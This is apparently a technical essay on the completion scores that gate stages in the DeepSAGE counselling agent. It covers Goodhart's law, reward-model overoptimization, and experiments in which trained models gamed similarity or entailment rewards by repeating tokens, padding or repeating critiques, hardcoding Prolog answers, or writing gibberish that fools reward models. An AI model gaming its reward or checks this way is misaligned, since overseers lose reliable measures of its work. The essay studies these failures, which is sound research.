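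The most likely explanation is that the commentary was written for an earlier choice of excerpts. That would be an ordinary editing mistake, but it means nobody has said in print whether the worried client met the goal. In the commentary, the exchange about splitting up the assignment also belongs to the homework stage and the next one to the feedback stage. If that is how the session ran, the controller had already left the homework stage when the client admitted doubting the plan. Without scores, it's impossible to tell whether the hesitant offer passed the gate or the turn limit ended the stage.

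Similarity is unlikely to separate a hesitant yes from a firm one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences of about 45 words that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their cosine is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. This is a single example with a different embedding model, and a hedge would count for more in a short reply. But it suggests that the degree of certainty, like negation, has little effect on the cosine.

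The entailment score for "I could maybe try" is hard to predict. Strictly, the reply doesn't entail that the client agrees, so the right label is neutral. But an annotator who reads it as a polite yes would choose entailment, and the model was trained on labels from both kinds of annotator. An entailment probability of 0.55 would fail the reply whatever its cosine, while 0.65 could be enough to pass. Whether a hedged reply passes may therefore depend on small differences in phrasing unrelated to how committed the client is.

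### Indirect acceptance

"I could do Tuesday" is an ordinary way to accept an invitation, but it doesn't mention homework, walks or agreement. Its cosine with "Client agrees to all homework" is likely to be low, and a careful annotator would label the pair neutral because someone could be free on Tuesday for many reasons. The counsellor's question makes clear what the client is agreeing to, but DeepSAGE's completion score leaves the question out.

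A client's "Yes" completes the homework stage if it answers "Will you go for a walk with a friend this week?", but not if it answers "Does the homework feel like too much?" DeepSAGE compares the same two texts in both cases, so even a better model would give both replies the same score, and one of the two decisions must be wrong. The same problem arises with "Four", which could be a mood rating or the number of hours the client slept.

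The first stage has a milder version of the problem. The counsellor greets the client and asks how they are feeling, and the client answers, "I guess I'm okay", then mentions feeling low and tired. Zhang and colleagues count this as a valid greeting, and in conversation it is, because answering "How are you?" is part of saying hello. Without the question, though, the reply looks much more like mood information, and it would arguably fit the goal of the mood check, two stages later, better than that of the greeting.

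In the agenda stage, the client says "I guess we could talk about school and the avoidance thing". The commentary treats this as confirming a topic that the counsellor proposed, but the counsellor never proposes it in the printed dialogue. The client may be referring to something said earlier. Because part of the conversation is missing, this reply is hard for a human reader to judge, and the score is computed with the same limitation for every reply.

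Training on dialogue wouldn't necessarily close the gap. The dialogue corpus of Welleck and colleagues pairs single utterances with single sentences about the speaker, such as "i like to play chess", and deliberately leaves out relationships that take more than two sentences to express. Both sentences in a pair are usually in the first person, so the corpus provides little training on third-person goals. It also labels greetings neutral because they carry no facts about the speaker, so a model trained on it would tend to score a greeting as neutral even when the greeting completes a stage.

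Welleck and colleagues also report that a model given only the hypothesis, without the premise, chose the right label for 52% of their dialogue pairs, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. Such a model had reached 69% on the photo-caption corpus. Evidently the wording of a hypothesis alone often hints at its label. In a stage check, the hypothesis is the fixed stage goal, so any such hint would raise or lower the entailment probability of every reply in that stage. This could matter most when the reply is just "Yes" or "Okay" and gives the model little else to go on. Some stages could then be easier to pass than others regardless of what clients say.

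### Completion in the client's own words

The best reply among DeepSAGE's samples is probably the one in the stage where the client applies the cognitive model. When asked about a specific situation, the client describes a paper that was due last week. They kept putting it off, felt "that voice telling me I wasn't going to finish it on time", then panicked and rushed through it the night before. The reply gives a thought, a feeling and a behaviour in the right order, all from the client's own life.

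The goal is "Client applies the model correctly and consistently". The reply, a story about a late paper, has none of the goal's distinctive words and isn't about models in any ordinary sense. The goal also doesn't explain what the model is. Someone who had never heard of cognitive behavioural therapy couldn't say whether the reply applies it, and the two scoring models get no more information than that person would. Low scores from both would be understandable, though the actual scores are unknown.

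A low cosine alone would fail the reply, but entailment models can recognise the same meaning in different words, at least in some conditions. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) used an entailment model to measure how varied a set of replies to the same message is. In one of its datasets, people had written five replies to each message, deliberately varying the wording, with meanings that were sometimes similar and sometimes different. For example, "Sorry, but I don't agree" and "I think you are wrong about that" have similar meanings. The model compared every reply with every other in both directions, for 20 comparisons per set. The more entailments it found, the less varied human judges considered the set, with a correlation of −0.65.

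This is good evidence that an entailment model can interpret everyday replies without any dialogue training. It is weaker evidence about stage goals. Both texts in each comparison were replies to the same message, so both were missing the same context, and there was no shift from "I" to "the client" between them. A measure based on 20 comparisons can also tolerate several mistakes that would matter in a gate, which relies on a single comparison. Finally, the model was related to DeepSAGE's but larger.

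The harm from underrating good replies is easy to overlook because the only visible effect is that the client tells another story, and then perhaps another. Some of the forced transitions in Zhang and colleagues' threshold test may have come after a client had met the goal on the first try.

### The direction of the errors

Comparing the two scores shows where one can correct the other. "Too high" means the score makes the reply look more complete than it is. None of the measurements used stage goals.

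| Kind of reply | Goal met? | Similarity | Entailment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking around the goal | No | Too high | About right | Similarity measured on other texts; entailment is reasoning |
| Echo | No | Too high | Probably too high | Similarity measured on other texts; entailment is reasoning |
| Plain denial in the goal's words | No | Too high | About right | Similarity measured on other texts; entailment is reasoning |
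| Partial denial ("all except the diary") | No | Too high | Possibly too high | Reasoning, with related measurements for similarity |
| Hedged agreement | Arguable | Close to that of firm agreement | Unpredictable | One example for similarity; entailment is reasoning |
| Indirect acceptance | Yes | Too low | Too low | Reasoning |
| Completion in the client's own words | Yes | Too low | Probably too low | Similarity measured on other texts; entailment is reasoning, with some evidence against |

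### Why averaging may not cancel the errors

Averaging the two scores helps when their errors differ, as they should when a client talks around the goal. But if a reply that only echoes the goal gets 0.9 for both similarity and entailment, the average is also 0.9. The second score then doesn't correct the error, though it appears to confirm the first.

The same holds for random errors. If the errors of both scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average's error is

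$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

With unrelated errors ($\rho = 0$), averaging reduces the typical error by about 29%. With a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 5%.

DeepSAGE requires a reply to score above a minimum on each model. Suppose each model wrongly passes 20 out of 100 replies that don't meet their goals. About 4 replies get past both minimums if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but all 20 do if both models are wrong about the same replies. A gate built from two equally accurate models could therefore be strict or lax, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

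The two scores' errors may overlap because both models can respond to the words that a reply shares with its goal. The evidence for this is strong for embeddings, but for entailment it's an inference from the training data. Someone asked to write a sentence that must be true given another will often trim or lightly reword the original, so a model trained on such pairs can score well by treating shared words as a sign of entailment. To the extent that DeepSAGE's model does this, its entailment probability is partly another similarity score. Both scores would then be higher for replies that reuse the goal's words than for replies that don't, such as "I could do Tuesday".

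Stasaski and Hearst's results suggest that the overlap is far from complete. On replies that people wrote, an embedding measure and an entailment measure tracked the intended variety of meaning about equally well, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.62. On replies that a language model generated at different levels of randomness, where much of the variety was in the wording, the correlations were 0.80 for the embedding measure and 0.58 for the best-known version of the entailment measure, a simple count. Entailment seems to depend less on wording than embeddings do, which supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to use both. But two measures can agree equally well with the truth and still be wrong about the same replies, so correlations like these can't show how often DeepSAGE's two scores fail together. Measuring that would require both scores for each reply and a human judgement of whether the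 client met the goal, but Zhang and colleagues report only the combined score.

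## How does searching for high scores turn errors into gaming?

Suppose a completion score wrongly passes 5% of unfinished replies when nobody is selecting replies by score. A developer or training program that searches for high scores will find overrated replies more often than chance would, so the 5% average no longer indicates how many errors to expect.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

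In the regressional variant, picking high scores also picks noise. A developer who tries twenty counsellor prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one will probably keep a fairly good prompt whose score also benefited from luck with the simulated clients. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest applicant probably isn't the best player.

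In the extremal variant, the search reaches a region where the proxy is no longer correlated with the goal. Among ordinary replies to a mood check, the ones closest to the goal sentence are probably more complete on average, since a client who mentions their mood is more likely to have rated it than one who talks about the weather. A reply that echoes the goal sentence, "I have given you my mood information", is even closer to it but contains no rating.

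The causal variant involves changing the proxy without changing what normally produces it. Intending to do their homework often leads clients to say "I agree". A counsellor who asks every client to repeat "I agree to all homework" gets the words without necessarily creating the intention. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as intervening on one of two things that have no causal link, which may leave the other unchanged.

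In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the proxy, such as a client who agrees with everything to end the session sooner.

The variants often occur together, but they are worth separating because they need different checks. Testing the winning prompt on new clients would expose a lucky result, but not a prompt that reliably produces echoes, because that prompt would score high again.

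### How much of the best score is error?

The regressional variant is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each score is the true degree of completion plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true advantage of a candidate that scores above average:

$$\text{true advantage} = \text{apparent advantage} \times \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

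Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of true completion across candidates, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of the best candidate's apparent advantage is error.

Suppose a developer writes ten questions for one stage, tries each on a simulated client and keeps the question with the highest score. True completion averages 0.50, and both true completion and the score's error have a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the winner of ten scores about 0.61, but its true completion is 0.55. With 1,000 questions, the winner scores about 0.73 and its true completion is 0.61. The longer search finds a better question, but it also doubles the gap between the score and true completion.

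*Embedded Agency* suggests that this variant is the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The developer can halve the winner's lead. If all the scores are equally noisy, this corrects the estimate without changing which question wins. But a question tested on ten clients needs a larger discount than one tested on a hundred, which can change the ranking.

The calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to true completion, which is doubtful for similarity and entailment scores. Echoes tend to score too high, while good answers in the client's own words probably score too low. If such errors are large enough, the top-scoring replies could be worse than average, and discounting the scores with the formula would not reveal it.

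### Why rare, very large errors are worse

Normally distributed errors are rarely far from their average. Heights are similar, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Statisticians call such distributions light-tailed. Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few people have thousands of times the average.

A rare fault in the example shows why the difference matters. Suppose one question in a thousand leads to a reply whose score has an error far larger than any real difference between questions. Suppose also, for now, that the score has no upper limit and that the size of these errors varies widely and is unrelated to true completion. Whenever the search includes such questions, it selects one of them, even though its true completion is only average.

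| Questions tried | Winner's true completion, normal errors only | Chance that the search includes a rare error | Winner's true completion, with rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 1% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 10% | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 63% | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | Nearly 100% | 0.50 |

A developer who tried only ten questions would almost certainly miss the fault. With 10,000 questions, the search does no better than choosing a question at random, even though the winning score is higher than in smaller searches.

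Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. One of their models of optimisation keeps every outcome whose score exceeds a threshold, much as a stage gate does. If the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with it, raising the threshold without limit returns the average quality of the surviving outcomes to its level without selection. If the errors are independent but sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error distribution is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

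Kwa and colleagues also studied a common safeguard, which penalises a model during training for moving far from its original behaviour. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an enormous average reward by very rarely producing an output whose score is far too high. Its behaviour hardly changes, so the penalty is tiny. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed scores, which suggests that heavy-tailed errors aren't common in practice. But they also thought that the errors were probably not independent of quality, so their reassuring result for light-tailed errors may not apply either.

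DeepSAGE's completion score stays between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be unlimited in size. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Capping the cosine at 0.7 helps keep the score bounded. An exact copy of the goal has a cosine of 1. If DeepSAGE stretched that cosine without capping it, the copy's similarity score would be 1.75, and its completion score would be 0.875 even with an entailment probability of zero, so it would pass the gate on wording alone. With the cap, the same copy gets a completion score of 0.5 and fails.

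But capping the score at 1 doesn't remove the advantage of an echo, because an error only has to be large enough to lift a bad reply above the good ones. Suppose an echo and an honest answer both have an entailment probability of 0.9, and the honest answer has a cosine of 0.5. The echo scores 0.95 and passes, while the honest answer scores 0.70 and fails.

The cap may also change which echoes a search finds. A cosine above 0.7 earns nothing extra, so an exact copy of the goal scores no higher than a reply that borrows enough of its wording to reach 0.7. Those partial echoes would be harder to notice in a transcript.

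### How a gate selects without learning

A gate that checks every reply and stops at the first high score also selects for errors, even if the agent never learns anything. Suppose each unfinished reply has a probability $p$ of passing by mistake, independently of the others. The probability of at least one mistaken pass in $k$ exchanges is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance per reply | 2 exchanges | 5 exchanges | 10 exchanges |
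|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

Under the counting rule in DeepSAGE's appendix, a limit of three turns allows two exchanges and a limit of ten allows five. If a turn is instead a full exchange, the longest stages allow ten exchanges. Because a long stage, such as the discussion of the diagnosis, allows more attempts than a short one, such as the mood check, the same score is much more likely to let an unfinished client through during the long stage.

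Retries also help clients who have met the goal but whose wording scores too low. If a finished client has a 70% chance of passing on each reply, five attempts raise it to 99.8%. But retries make finished and unfinished clients harder to tell apart. On one attempt, the finished client is 14 times as likely to pass as the unfinished one, at 70% against 5%. After five attempts, the finished client is only about 4 times as likely to have passed.

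These figures depend on the replies being independent, but in a real conversation a client's replies to similar questions tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, one client in twenty always passes by mistake and the others never do, so the figure stays at 5% however many exchanges there are. If the average chance per reply stays the same, the true figure for five exchanges would therefore lie between 5% and 23%.

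The chance of a mistaken pass may not stay the same from one reply to the next. DeepSAGE gives the counsellor model the stage goal in its prompt, so the counsellor's questions could move the client towards the goal's wording. If the chance rose by two percentage points with each reply, from 5% to 13%, the chance of at least one mistaken pass over five exchanges would be 38%. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to label whole conversations rather than isolated replies.

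### What happens as the search continues

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of searching longer for answers that a reward model scores highly. Reward models are language models trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then searched for answers that a proxy scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

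They searched in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward, and training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each search had gone with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

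With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain turns into a loss. Both depend on the search method and the proxy. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers, and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then successfully tested its predictions on searches of up to 60,000.

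The fall indicates that ordinary noise is not the only cause. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score, even if part of the increase were error. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, because the search moves towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the search could run longer before the gold score fell.

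These 2022 experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work has found similar patterns. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, although a quadratic curve in $d$ did about equally well. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

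Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of training data affects the peak, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe with a clean formula. If $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

More searching helps until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that, the data can't support further gain, and continuing risks over-optimisation. Collecting more data raises this limit on the gain very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons.

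Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and searches of up to 8,192 answers. When the preference labels had no noise, that part explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. They left tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work. Their formula gives how high the gain peaks but not how steeply it falls afterwards.

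None of these experiments used similarity or entailment scores, so a builder can't use their coefficients to decide when to stop optimising a completion score. But the dependence on data is a reason for caution. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, only comparisons relevant to the current prompt help. DeepSAGE's entailment model learned from about a million labelled sentence pairs, very few of which can have resembled a client's reply paired with a stage goal. The score may therefore support much less searching than one would expect from a million labels.

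### What the agent controls

How far a search can go depends on what the agent can vary and how often training can adjust it. DeepSAGE's policy only chooses one of seven intentions in each exchange, and training doesn't change the language model that puts them into words. Over five exchanges, the policy can choose from 16,807 sequences of intentions, but it has no direct control over the phrasing, which strongly affects both scores.

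Its training was also short. Zhang and colleagues capped each of the 200 training conversations at 60 utterances and updated the policy after every 1,000 interactions, which allows at most 12 updates, or 6 if an interaction is a full exchange. Proximal Policy Optimization also discourages an update from raising an action's probability by more than about 20%. An intention that started with a probability of one in seven and rose by 20% at each of six updates would end at about 43%. The limit isn't strict, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how little training there was to discover and reinforce a trick.

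The choices in DeepSAGE's sessions don't suggest that it found a way to exploit errors in the score. No intention accounted for more than 28% of the choices in any stage, compared with 14% if all seven were equally common. This is weak evidence, because a policy could use an ordinary mix of intentions and still learn to time them to bring out overrated replies. Training also used a different reward formula from the completion score, so any pressure to raise the completion score was indirect.

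The developers, Zhang and colleagues, also ran only a small search, comparing eight combinations of completion threshold and reward weight. They didn't choose the combination with the highest average score, so choosing among those settings can't have inflated the score much.

An agent trained on every word it writes has far more freedom. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{517}$ possible sequences of 110 tokens, the maximum length of a DeepSAGE counsellor reply. Most are nonsense, but training can find nonsense that scores well. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find gibberish that a leading reward model scored above GPT-5's answers at least 97% of the time. Random tokens scored very low, so testing the reward model on random text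 would have missed the problem.

That attack deliberately dropped the usual requirement to write readable language, and the attacker wrote the scored text directly. A counselling agent can affect the completion score only through the client's reply, which makes the search harder. But the result shows how much the range of possible outputs matters. The agent's size may matter less. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation, although two sizes are too few to establish a rule.

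So the absence of visible gaming in DeepSAGE is weak evidence about what would happen if the same score trained a language model's wording over thousands of updates. Anyone who made that change would need to check for gaming again, even if the stage goals, scoring models and threshold stayed the same.

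## What happened when models were trained on similarity or entailment rewards?

Researchers have used similarity and entailment as training rewards for several tasks, with results ranging from gaming to real improvement. None of the six experiments described here trained an agent to complete the stages of a conversation. Most trained models to write text such as summaries or programs, and the one dialogue experiment trained single replies in casual chat. In all six, the trained model wrote the text that was scored, which a counselling agent doesn't do. We therefore can't estimate from these experiments how often an agent would game a completion score, but they do show that models can learn to exploit errors in similar scores.

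### Gaming

Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, trained a small neural network to write sentences like those in a large collection of books. It got no prompt, so any sentence would do if it resembled the collection. Their similarity reward used BERT's vector for each word, which depends on the words around it, and measured the distance $d$ to the nearest of up to 100 stored vectors for typical uses of that word. Each word earned

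$$e^{-0.06\,d^2}$$

and the sentence earned the average over its words. A word in a thoroughly typical context earned close to 1, and a word in a strange context earned close to 0.

With this reward alone, the network repeated punctuation marks and function words (like "the" and "of"), which the measure wrongly scored highly. Schmidt and Hofmann observed that BERT seems to embed such tokens differently from other words. They then reduced the embedding reward to a quarter of the total and used BLEU, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with reference texts, for the rest.

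In the table, perplexity measures how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicts the sentences, so lower perplexity usually means more fluent sentences. The other columns measure variety.

| Sentences from | Perplexity | Share of sentences that are unique | Share of four-token sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The books | 111 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary training, no reward | 944 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
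| BLEU reward | 224 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| BLEU and embedding reward | 118 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

The network trained on the combined reward scored almost as well as the books on perplexity. But most of its sentences followed a few templates, especially direct speech, such as "jacques, i'll kill him." Direct speech appeared in 95% of the network's output, compared with 40% of the training sentences.

Scoring each sentence separately, which both rewards do, is a more likely cause of this than the embeddings, because the network produced direct speech 99% of the time with BLEU alone as the reward. A sentence of direct speech resembles the books, and the network lost no reward by writing another one. Schmidt and Hofmann added a bonus for randomness to keep the output varied, but when they raised the bonus, the output became extremely random. A completion score also rates each reply separately, so a counsellor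 that asked every client the same question would lose no reward either.

That experiment used a small network and an early training algorithm, but newer models trained with a better measure of similarity also gamed the reward in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues trained language models to critique two answers to a question and then judge which is better. Rewarding the verdict alone is risky because a judge with two options can often guess right, and they found that 20% to 30% of the correct verdicts from existing judges came with flawed critiques. They therefore added a reward for similarity to a critique that a person had written about the same two answers. To measure similarity, they had another language model, GPT-5 mini, list the main points in both critiques and match them, rather than comparing embeddings.

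The first reward was recall, the share of the person's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. If the person made two points, a judge that makes two points and matches one of them has a recall of 0.5, while a judge that lists twenty complaints and happens to include both has a recall of 1.

Precision is the share of the judge's points that match one of the person's. For the judge with twenty complaints it is only 0.1. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

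$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Wang and colleagues switched to F1 and gave the judge a bonus whenever F1 exceeded 0.5. Padding no longer helps, because the list of twenty scores 0.18 and the shorter critique scores 0.5.

This worked at first, but in the later stages of longer training runs, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became far too long and its similarity reward climbed, while its verdicts got worse. Repetition probably raised F1 because the scoring model counted each repeat as another match. Suppose a judge makes four points, one of which matches one of the two points a person made. Its precision is 0.25, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.33, too low for the bonus. If it makes the matching point ten times instead of once, its precision rises to 10/13 and its F1 to 0.61, so it gets the bonus without adding any new content. Wang and colleagues then told the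 scoring model to check for repetition first.

An accuracy test before training had not revealed the problem with recall. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and checked how often each measure agreed with the labels. When they used their most accurate scoring model and counted every point, recall matched the labels on 46 critiques and F1 on 42. When they used GPT-5 mini and counted only the main points, each measure matched on 42. Recall therefore looked at least as good as F1 until a model was trained on it. The 49 critiques came from models that had not yet learned to pad, and a builder who tests a completion score on ordinary client replies could miss problems for the same reason.

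### A reward that hardly changed the model

A reward can also fail because the model learns almost nothing from it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reconstruct a short text from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the text. They then tried to improve the reconstructions with several rewards.

One of the rewards was BERTScore, which uses contextual embeddings to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. The model wrote eight reconstructions of each training text. After some filtering, Zhao and colleagues paired the highest-scoring reconstruction with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the model on 18,295 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring text.

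For comparison, they trained other copies with rewards based on question answering. A language model used only the reconstruction to answer a question about the original text's gist or one of its details, then graded the answer against the original. The table shows the results on 1,560 new texts.

| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
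| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore didn't raise BERTScore, so this isn't gaming. The slight drops in the other two columns could be chance. Perhaps the model had already learned to reproduce the original text token by token, which is close to what BERTScore measures, and had little left to gain.

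The results for the question-based rewards are more worrying for anyone who uses similarity as a metric. Both rewards improved the reconstructions but lowered BERTScore, by 18% for gist and 14% for detail. A developer choosing among these four models by BERTScore would have kept the one with no further training and rejected the two best.

The same language model supplied the question-based rewards and graded the final results, so part of those gains may reflect what that model accepts. But with the gist reward, the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the original, measured by a simple count, fell from 0.232 to 0.201. The reconstructions apparently captured the general meaning better but the specifics slightly less well.

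### More similarity without more correct answers

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small language model to solve school math word problems by writing programs in Prolog. A Prolog program states facts and rules from which the computer derives the answer, so a person can check each step. Of the similarity rewards, theirs is the closest to DeepSAGE's score because it uses the same embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

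When the reward covered only correct answers and proper formatting, the model reasoned in ordinary sentences and then wrote a Prolog program that simply stated the result. In one example, it worked out in words that Louise had ten more cakes to bake, and its program set the answer to 10. Mellgren and colleagues reasonably call this reward hacking, because the point of using Prolog was to have reasoning that people could check. The model was gaming the correctness reward, and a similarity reward was part of the attempt to fix this.

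The new reward compared the model's program with a reference program for the same problem. It averaged their cosine similarity with the share of the reference's predicate names (the labels for facts and relations) that the model also used, then scaled the result to between 0.5 and 2. The correctness reward was 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong number. A program that gave a wrong number but closely matched the reference could therefore receive a total reward of 3, more than the 2.5 for a correct program that looked nothing like the reference.

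Mellgren and colleagues tested this with four prompts, each on the same 375 problems. The table shows the results without and with the similarity reward when the model had one try per problem. Similarity is scored from 0 to 100. A program passes the structure check if it defines at least one predicate besides the final answer and has at least one arithmetic constraint.

| Prompt | Similarity | Correct answers | Passed the structure check |
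|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.2 → 17.6 | 77.9% → 80.3% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Numbered steps | 5.6 → 29.1 | 85.3% → 73.6% | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| A named predicate for every number | 31.2 → 33.3 | 34.4% → 33.1% | 49.6% → 46.4% |
| Review your own reasoning | 1.6 → 4.5 | 74.4% → 79.7% | 0.8% → 0.0% |

Similarity rose with every prompt. The share of correct answers rose with two prompts and fell with the other two, and its average fell from 68.0% to 66.7%. When the model had up to 20 tries per problem, the average was about 82.7% with either reward. So the increase in similarity didn't lead to more correct answers overall, but it didn't reliably lead to fewer either. The 12-point drop with the numbered-steps prompt is too large to attribute to the choice of problems, but it could be specific to that training run, since Mellgren and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed.

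The structure column gives a better reason to suspect gaming. Mellgren and colleagues meant the similarity reward to encourage meaningful use of Prolog. With the numbered-steps prompt, similarity rose fivefold, yet 97% of the programs failed a fairly basic check for symbolic reasoning. The programs seem to have become more like the references mainly on the surface. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a program with sensible predicates but no constraint also fails the check. But when Mellgren and colleagues added a reward for structure, along with several other changes, 67% of the programs passed with the same prompt. The model could evidently learn to write such programs, but it hadn't learned to from the similarity reward.

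### Real improvement

Despite the gaming, Wang and colleagues' judges improved. Their main 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 0.648 over seven benchmarks, against 0.616 for an otherwise identical judge trained without the similarity reward, and scored higher on all seven. They also used the judge to train another language model and compared its answers with those of a model trained by a verdict-only judge. Averaged over four outside judges, the model trained with the similarity-based judge won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so it hadn't won by padding them. The same kind of reward produced gaming in some runs and a real gain in others, depending on how the researchers computed it and how long they trained.

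The best evidence for entailment comes from summarisation. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, wanted to stop a language model from adding unsupported claims to one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They used the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and rewarded the model for summaries that the article entailed:

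$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\log p(\text{entailment}) - \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi(\text{summary})}{\pi_0(\text{summary})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The last term is the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, which discourages the model in training from forgetting how to summarise. Roit and colleagues trained one version with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and another with a stronger penalty, with $\alpha$ at 0.2. They also generated the summaries with different amounts of randomness.

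Three people rated each of 100 summaries from each model. The other rows in the table come from automatic measurements.

| Measure | Before | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Covers the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
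| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Share of tokens that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

Roit and colleagues expected that a model might game this reward by saying very little or by copying the article. "A company reported its results" follows from almost any article about company results, and a copied sentence follows from its source. With the weaker penalty, the summaries got 18% shorter and used more of the article's words. But people found them more likely to cover the important information, which would be unlikely if the summaries had become vague. The copied passages also stayed very short, shorter than those from two earlier systems designed for factual accuracy.

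With the weaker penalty, the entailment model's figure rose by 31 percentage points and the human figure by 29, so the proxy closely matched its goal. Using the same entailment model to remove unsupported summaries from the training data, without reinforcement learning, raised the human figure by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error.

The final level of the entailment score was much less trustworthy than its increase. After training, the entailment model accepted about 95% of the summaries, while people accepted 57%. If the 100 rated summaries were typical, at least 38% of all summaries passed the entailment model but contained something people would call unsupported. The raters were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation, so some of those errors were probably minor. But the reward barely increases when the summarizer corrects a summary that already has a high entailment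 probability, so further training could remove the last 5% that the entailment model rejects and leave most of the errors that people found.

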